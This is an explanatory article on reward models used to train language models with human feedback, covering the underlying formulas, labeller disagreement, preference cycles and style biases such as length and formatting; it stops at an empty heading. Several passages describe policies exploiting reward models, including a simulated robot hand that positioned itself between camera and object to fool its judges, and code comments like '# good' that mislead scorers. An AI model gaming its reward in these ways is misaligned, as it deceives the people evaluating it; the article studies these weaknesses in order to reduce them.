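# Reward models as proxies for human preference, and their weakness in specialised domains

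## What is a reward model, and why does training rely on one?

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and an answer and return a score that estimates how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that its later answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the score is used in place of a human judgment, the result of training depends on how closely the two match. A close match is hard to achieve in fields such as law and medicine, where a layperson often cannot tell a sound answer from one that only seems plausible.

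Training needs a stand-in for human preference because a language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and that objective does not separate grave errors from trivial ones. An invented fact and a poor choice between two synonyms both count as departures from the text, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. For most requests, nobody has a formula for a good answer that a model could be trained on instead. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the example of a user who wants a funny reply, since no one can state objective criteria for funny. The formulas that do exist are crude. ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts the wording that a summary shares with one a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that a reward model predicted human preferences better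 than ROUGE did, and that training against the reward model produced better summaries, according to human judges.

Training produces too many answers for people to grade them all. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes training steps that each use 128 prompts with 16 answers per prompt, or 2,048 answers. At a minute per answer, one step would take a person 34 hours to grade, and training runs for many steps. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the same problem with simulated robots and video games, and their solution is still the standard one. They collected human judgements on less than 1% of the system's interactions, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions for the rest.

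### From human choices to a score

The training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model and forerunner of ChatGPT, is a simple example of the process. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with prompts, most of which customers had typed into an OpenAI test page. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of them, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 of these answered prompts so that it could produce passable answers before further training.

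Next, the language model generated several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them. Each ranking was split into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Each pair, with its prompt, forms a preference pair, in which one answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Ranking has a practical advantage over marking each answer out of ten. Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare more easily than they assign absolute scores, at least in some domains.

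The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The team removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next word, and trained the model to output a single number, the score, instead. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), while the largest policy had 175 billion. The team used the smaller size partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 further prompts and no human labels.

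### The Bradley–Terry formula

Human labels say which answer won, and a reward model has to output a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

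Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a human prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Gaps of 0, 2 and 3 would give 50%, 88% and 95%. If the human chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the human chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 27%, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes to narrow the gap, with a correction 2.7 times as strong.

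The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would yield the same 73% and the same loss, so nothing in the training data fixes where zero lies. Developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. The shift can even differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 5 on a tax question and 3 on a request for a poem therefore does not show that the tax answer is better. A high score also does not mean that an answer is good enough to use, because the model learned only which of two answers people liked more, and both may have been wrong. The formula also assumes that one scale can represent everyone's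 choices, an assumption with well-known limits.

### Putting the score to use

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score acts as the reward. Lambert describes the training loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

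A second term holds the policy back. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy and subtract a penalty as the trained version moves away from it:

total reward = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the trained policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) the probability under the frozen copy, and β a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points. The average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from the starting policy's. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the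 reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable. Without a restraint like this, the policy is prone to overoptimisation, in which the score continues to rise after true quality has stopped improving.

Developers can also use the same score to improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers to a prompt and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. With N at 16, the developer pays to generate sixteen answers for each one the user receives.

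Developers can also select outputs in advance and train on those with the highest scores. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes sampling N revisions of a draft, keeping the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuning on the revisions kept. The scorer there measured how well a revision incorporated a person's written comments, but a reward model could do the same job. Ouyang and colleagues also used a reward model to choose among versions of their fine-tuned model, based on the average score of each version's answers.

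### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

The model described so far is called a scalar reward model because it outputs only a single number. Running it takes little compute, since one pass over the text produces the score, but its output includes no explanation of the score.

A generative reward model is a language model that judges answers by writing out a verdict or score, often after some reasoning. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* receives a conversation and two candidate answers, and writes an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of both. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it on human preference data, with a penalty for each point of difference between its numbers and the human ones. If people scored two answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the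 model gave both answers a 3 with a ranking of 3, the penalty was three points. The model is still trained to match human preferences, but it can reason about an answer before scoring it.

The third kind has no separate network at all. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy straight from preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above, reward minus KL penalty, and used the fact that its best possible policy has an exact form:

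π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since the possible answers are too many. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its frozen copy:

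DPO loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β ln [π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve that turned a gap of 1.0 into 73%. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and does so most strongly on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one implies a preference of only 53%, so there is plenty of room for further change. The quantity β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is the implicit reward. Anyone who holds both models can read it off and use it to rank answers, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, did when they tested DPO-trained models alongside ordinary reward models. Dropping the separate network therefore does not drop the assumption that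 the preference pairs point to good answers.

### From backflips to chatbots

In early experiments, which did not involve language, Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which looked better. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that movement by hand.

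Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in 2020, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to the many kinds of requests customers typed. The contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

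A month later Anthropic published its own assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human judgements. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers in one set of conversations. In another set, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and compared its answers for harmlessness.

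These judges were mostly contractors and crowdworkers. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output. That is a sensible standard for a general assistant, but meeting it is weak evidence that someone can assess a legal argument or a drug dose.

### What laboratories do now

Since then, laboratories have moved much of their training to verifiable rewards, which come from a check that a program can run, such as running unit tests on a piece of code or comparing a final answer with the known one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can. A program returns the same result every time with very little compute, while a learned reward is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. *Mellum2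 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which every prompt had a correctness check that a program could run, so the team trained no reward model and avoided the noise that one would have added.

Model graders fall in between. A correct answer in science can take many forms, and a rigid program may fail to recognise some of them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that using a language model to check science and mathematics answers led to results 2.0% better on average than using a standard rule-based checker for mathematics. This kind of grader judges whether an answer is correct, not whether people would like it. Other graders apply a rubric, a written list of criteria, so they can assess tasks without a single right answer. However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the model applying the rubric.

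General-purpose assistants still need preference scores, and the reports show several ways to include them in training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* ran a stage of verifiable rewards, then RLHF, then verifiable rewards again. Nemotron 3.5 Super, a later NVIDIA model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), was trained on both kinds of reward at once in its general reinforcement learning stage, where each sample went to the verifier or reward model that suited it. *GLM-5* (2026) combines three signals for general conversation and describes a weakness of each. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models, which score the finished answer, give steady and efficient training signals but are easier for the policy to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more from one run to the next.

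Generative reward models have gained ground despite the computing power they need. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) explains that when a judge reasons before it scores, the reward step becomes a heavy user of computing power, alongside answer generation and training. Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, so NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranged the answers in a ring and compared each only with its neighbours, which cut the number of pairs to 16. It judged each pair a second time in swapped order to cancel any bias towards the first position. A few months later, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing every pair to get a better signal.

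The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made the clearest break with the older design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which dropped scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself acts as the generative reward model, guided by rubrics, and training improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. In specialist fields, however, a gap in the model's knowledge could then affect both the answer and the grade. The generative reward model of *Step 3.5 Flash* still uses the Bradley–Terry idea, learning from preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

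Training still needs a learned judgement for tasks where quality depends partly on taste or context. *GLM-5* uses mixed rewards for tasks that include writing, role-playing, translation and subjective questions, and adds empathy and natural style as aims in their own right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF. An automatic check usually captures a narrow notion of quality, and a correct answer may still be unclear or badly suited to the person who asked.

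Only some questions in professional work have answers that a program can check. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA built a training environment for financial analysis in which a model wrote analyst-style questions from company filings. The team verified the answers by voting across repeated model runs and by having a model select among candidates. This approach suits questions about a figure in a filing much better than questions about whether a contract clause protects a client or whether a reply to a worried patient is safe to act on. A program seldom has a known answer to compare against for those judgements, so training has to draw on preferences, rubrics or the judgement of another model.

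## How closely can one score stand for human preferences?

A reward model is useful to the extent that the answers it scores highly benefit the people who receive them. Nobody measures that benefit directly, so training relies on a chain of substitutes. The first is what a careful judge would approve, and a hurried labeller's choice stands in for that. The dataset records only part of that choice, and the reward model predicts what the dataset contains. Later steps cannot recover what an earlier one lost, because the model learns only from the labels.

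### From benefit to a label

The gap between what people approve of and what benefits them is the hardest to close. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that reward models learn from human approval, so training can favour answers that people like but that do them no good. An answer that sounds confident may win approval even when it is wrong. They argue this point without measuring it, but they cite experiments that fit it. In one, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it, because the judges could not tell the difference. In another, evaluators with unlimited time to check model-written summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. Labellers may do even worse on legal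 or medical claims that they cannot check.

Labellers have limited time, and companies often pay them per example, which rewards speed. They also judge answers on behalf of other people. Ouyang and colleagues note that InstructGPT's labellers had not written the customers' prompts and could not see where an answer would be used.

Some choices may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9% of 683 such pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

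*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI answers and then had to justify the pick. On four trials per participant, the page secretly showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time, and some defended the rejected answer by citing its contents. They could not see both answers while justifying the pick, so poor memory may explain part of the result. Even so, participants who missed a swap so soon after choosing probably did not have a strong preference.

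A labeller may weigh accuracy, clarity, tone and safety, but the dataset records only which answer won. Oprea and Bâra (2026) argue in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that this compression can lead a reward model to learn superficial patterns, such as favouring longer answers. The label also omits how much better the winner was. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always rates type A answers 1. Type B answers are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them 0. The evaluator's ratings of B average 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons.

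Some datasets ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer, but these ratings add less information than one might hope. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset with several annotators per pair of answers. Another annotator agreed with the others' choice only 3.65 percentage points more often when they had stated strong preferences than when they had stated weak ones. Datasets can also contain errors. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, went unnoticed for months, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

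### How often people agree

Agreement between labellers roughly indicates how much signal the labels carry. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labellers who produced training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. A separate group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Casper and colleagues found rates from 63% to 77% across three early RLHF projects, counting agreement among annotators and between annotators and researchers.

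InstructGPT's reward model predicted a labeller's choices about as well as a second labeller would have. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, then trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of labellers they had not. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular people. But all the labellers worked from the same instructions, so the test does not measure how well the models would predict the preferences of a wider public.

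Lambert and colleagues, who built RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, say that accuracy on older preference test sets is limited to 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. They take this figure from earlier work, and their own results suggest it is only approximate, since several models they tested averaged about 75% across four older test sets.

One reason a model can pass such a figure is that the agreement rate between two people is not itself the ceiling. Suppose that on every pair 84% of labellers favour the same answer. Two labellers agree if both side with the majority or both with the minority:

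0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

A model that always picked the majority's answer would match 84% of individual labels. If labellers are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is again 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, but no model can match more than 73% of labels. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with a maximum match rate anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

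Finding the true ceiling on accuracy takes several labels per pair, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one because of cost. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic design preferences, had five raters judge each pair, and on average 74.1% of them sided with the majority. The paper recommends reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, majority and split pairs, and treats any overall accuracy above 78% on its data as a probable sign of leaked test data or faulty labels.

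### What accuracy near the ceiling can hide

A reward model that predicts its labellers as well as any model could will also predict their mistakes. If nine out of ten lay readers prefer a fluent answer that misstates the deadline for bringing a lawsuit, a reward model is scored as more accurate when it ranks that answer above a correct one. Testing the trained policy on people may not expose the problem. Casper and colleagues note that such tests usually measure human approval again, so the errors in training and evaluation tend to coincide.

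Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters by only 0.9 points, so an audit that checked accuracy alone could easily miss corruption that light. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap between that model's scores for chosen and rejected answers, while a 2-billion-parameter model's gap halved at about 33%. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when the swaps were made in the pairs with the widest gaps.

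A reward model can also predict the majority's choice correctly without reflecting how divided people are. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority labels from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 79%. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 66%. Where annotators took opposite sides, the model's scores were similar to those where everyone agreed. Training a policy on these scores therefore pushes it towards one side of a dispute about as strongly as towards an answer that everyone likes.

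### Majority preferences that form a cycle

Using a single score assumes that the labels reflect one underlying ordering of the answers, but a group of people may not have one. For example, a request to explain mortgages might get three answers: a short summary (A), a worked example (B) and a full technical account (C). Three groups of equal size rank them as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
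|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three equally sized groups of people compare answers A, B and C. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each group is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No single score can represent them, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Bradley–Terry training fits these preferences best by scoring all three answers equally, which predicts a 50% preference for every pair, although the actual majority is 67%.

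A small change in the population can then change what everyone gets. If group 1 makes up 34% of people and the others 33% each, A gets the highest score. A policy that only maximises the score will give everyone A, although 66% would rather have C. If group 2 has the 34% instead, everyone gets B. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar flip in another three-group example.

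It is less clear how often such cycles occur among real labellers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under the assumptions of its mathematical model, any three answers form a cycle with at least some fixed probability, so a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The proof does not measure how often cycles occur in labelled data. Using a language model as the judge may not remove cycles either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that language models' choices can form cycles over repeated comparisons, and proposes that each model mixes several orderings, each consistent on its own.

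### Averaging a divided group

A cycle needs at least three groups, but averaging can distort the preferences of just two. Suppose an assistant can give a short, medium, long or padded answer. Half of the labellers rank them short, medium, padded, long. The other half rank them long, medium, padded, short. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the medium answer 0.53 above both the short and the long one. The model then predicts that 63% of people prefer medium to short and 63% prefer medium to long, but the true figure is 50% in both cases. Training pushes the policy towards the medium answer, although neither group likes it best. The medium answer scores highest because all labellers prefer it to the padded one, while only half prefer the short answer to the padded one, and only half prefer the long answer to it.

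*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general rule behind this. Its term "hidden context" means anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion they applied. With hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. In the example, the medium answer averages (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.67, and the short and long answers each average 0.5.

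The Borda count barely reflects how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot trained on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Poorer students then lose advice on how to afford college, while the majority gains only a little convenience. A second, more reassuring theorem in the paper shows that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value to the labellers if the noise from hidden context is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. Careless slips may well meet that condition, but differences in income do not, because income affects the value people place on some answers much more than on others.

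Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed the effect in real training data. They trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another on its harmlessness comparisons, then tested both on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of the prompts, and the harmlessness model did so for 3.7%. A model trained on both sets, without being given the criterion used for each pair, scored it higher for 25.1%.

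The harm from averaging depends on why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They looked for causes in a sample from each, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, annotators disagreed over a 356-word and a 53-word reply to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Formatting was a cause in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 32% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts in 20% and 22%. Overall, more than 75% of disagreements involved matters like these, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to individual taste rather than annotator mistakes.

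Factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Some annotators had missed an error or thought it mattered less than others did. This smaller category matters most for specialist questions, and treating it as a difference in taste would be a mistake. Better-qualified labellers should help, though clinicians can also disagree about which answer is best.

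### Alternatives to a single average

One reply is to drop the score and model comparisons directly. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two answers together and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Nothing forces its outputs into one ordering, so it can represent a cycle. The training goal also changes, from the highest score to the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

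π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′) ]

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, the point in a two-player game at which neither player gains by changing strategy. When group 1 makes up 34% in the mortgage example, the equilibrium policy gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. No other policy can win more than half of its comparisons against that mixture, and a small change in group sizes changes the proportions only slightly. To approximate the equilibrium, one algorithm from Munos and colleagues compares the policy's answer with one drawn from a blend of the current and starting policies, and uses the policy's probability of winning as the reward. They tried the method on text summarisation, with another language model as the judge.

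The mixture is fairer to the groups than always giving A, but it chooses each answer at random. Someone in group 1 gets A about a third of the time, whatever they need. The preference model also still learns from labels, so it misses whatever labellers' picks fail to capture about what benefits users.

Another approach keeps the score but adds a measure of how much people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A developer can then rank answers by a value near the bottom of the range, which penalises those that some labellers would strongly reject. In one version, the model ranked the harmful reply higher on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from the cautious ranking rule, since the same model ranked the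 harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time when it used average scores. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models were also better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs that labellers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also trains reward models to predict both a mean and a spread.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues against averaging preferences across users at all. If 60% of annotators like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a poor match on all three. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for text tailored to individual users.

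Personalisation depends on each user having stable preferences to learn, and the evidence for that is mixed. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. A personal reward model trained on such ratings would fit noise. But the researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportion can't be generalised to all ratings.

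There are also reasons to keep aggregating preferences, several of which Gârbacea sets out in order to rebut them. Shared behaviour is easier to audit and regulate, separate models cost more, and current assistants already satisfy many users. Giving more weight to people who feel strongly would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to whoever holds the most extreme views. In the example of the short and long answers, the medium one may well be the sensible choice for a developer who cannot tell which kind of reader is asking. Pooling labellers' votes also improves the estimate when one answer is clearly better and they differ mainly through random slips.

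Gârbacea also says that personalisation may change tone, length and technical depth, but that factual accuracy and safety-critical information must be the same for every user. In specialist work such as medicine, a personalised score could help a chatbot explain a drug differently to a nurse and to a patient, but it would not show whether the dose is right. A vote among labellers who do not know the correct dose would not show this either.

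## Which subtle differences do reward models miss?

Two answers can look alike even though one gets a fact wrong, drops a qualification, strikes the wrong tone or ignores part of the instruction. For example, two answers about a drug can differ only in the dose. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat that named quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong, and 4.66 to the wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct sentence a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one and a 46% chance of being preferred to the long one.

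### How a cue comes to stand for quality

A reward model learns whatever predicts the labels, including features that merely accompany good answers. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, each with one clearly longer answer. In 950 pairs both answers are accurate, and labellers choose the longer one in 760 because it usually covers more. In the other 50, one answer contains a subtle error, which the labellers always catch. The faulty answer is longer in 25 of those pairs.

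A reward model that scores answers only by length picks the chosen answer in 760 + 25 = 785 pairs, or 78.5%. Bradley–Terry training would make it always score the longer answer ln(0.785 / 0.215), or about 1.30 points, higher. A model that also detected every error would get 810 pairs right, or 81.0%, so detecting errors adds only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on this dataset. On a test where the wrong answer is always longer, the length-only model would score 0% and the error-detecting model 100%.

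Reward models also learn to use length much more easily than subtle technical distinctions. The two responses in a training pair nearly always differ in length, while the difference between superposition and entanglement may come up once in the whole dataset. Bullet points, confident phrasing and agreement with the user are easier to learn for the same reason.

Real datasets are less skewed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of Skywork, a widely used family of open reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. The trained models favoured such cues far more than people did. On test pairs that exaggerated one of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), the feature's correlation averaged −0.12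 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraphs to these cues.

### Substance against style

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to measure how much an answer's style interferes with a reward model's judgement of its content. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote nearly all the correct and incorrect answers, so a reward model could not succeed by favouring a stronger model's answers. For general chat, the team prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled answers until they had one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

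The correct and wrong answers each come in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three the correct answer is more elaborate, in three the styles match, and in three the wrong answer is more elaborate. The last group can pair a correct chat answer of about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a wrong one of nearly 490.

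| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, yet it fell below chance when style favoured the wrong answer, scoring 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR did better when the wrong answer was the elaborate one, which suggests it simply favours short answers. The middle column is the cleanest measure of sensitivity to substance because style doesn't help there. Even the Skywork model missed a quarter of those pairs.

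These scores date from 2024. The short answers in RM-Bench are summaries, so a hard comparison can pair a brief, correct answer with a more detailed one that contains a single mistake. RM-Bench always counts the correct answer as better, but a reader might sometimes prefer the more detailed one.

Liu and colleagues also compared scalar reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO models trained on the same four datasets. The DPO models averaged 57.5% to 62.1%, and the scalar models 52.2% to 60.1%. Without the frozen starting policy to compare against, the DPO averages dropped to between 44.6% and 54.4%. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain.

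### The same answer in different words

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) instead made 28 kinds of surface change to pairs from the RewardBench tests, none of which should affect which answer is better. Some were ordinary, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were designed to mislead the reward model, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the better code and "# good" after every line of the worse code.

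All ten leading reward models lost accuracy on the changed pairs, and some changes pushed models below chance. The scalar model that ranked first on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every chosen answer happened to put its result in a box, and every rejected answer put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of its apparent skill at mathematics came from recognising the box.

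Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward model in the usual way. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat pairs and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning pairs across the changes. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points on both kinds of pair. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so a few may have changed the meaning and justified a different score.

They reduced the problem by adding a second term to the loss:

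loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here s is the human rating of answer y, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets how heavily training penalises different scores for the same content. The drop on chat pairs shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, although training had used only paraphrases and most of the test changes were of other kinds. Accuracy on the unaltered chat pairs fell by 3.1 points, perhaps because some of the original accuracy may have come from surface patterns.

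### Degrees of correctness

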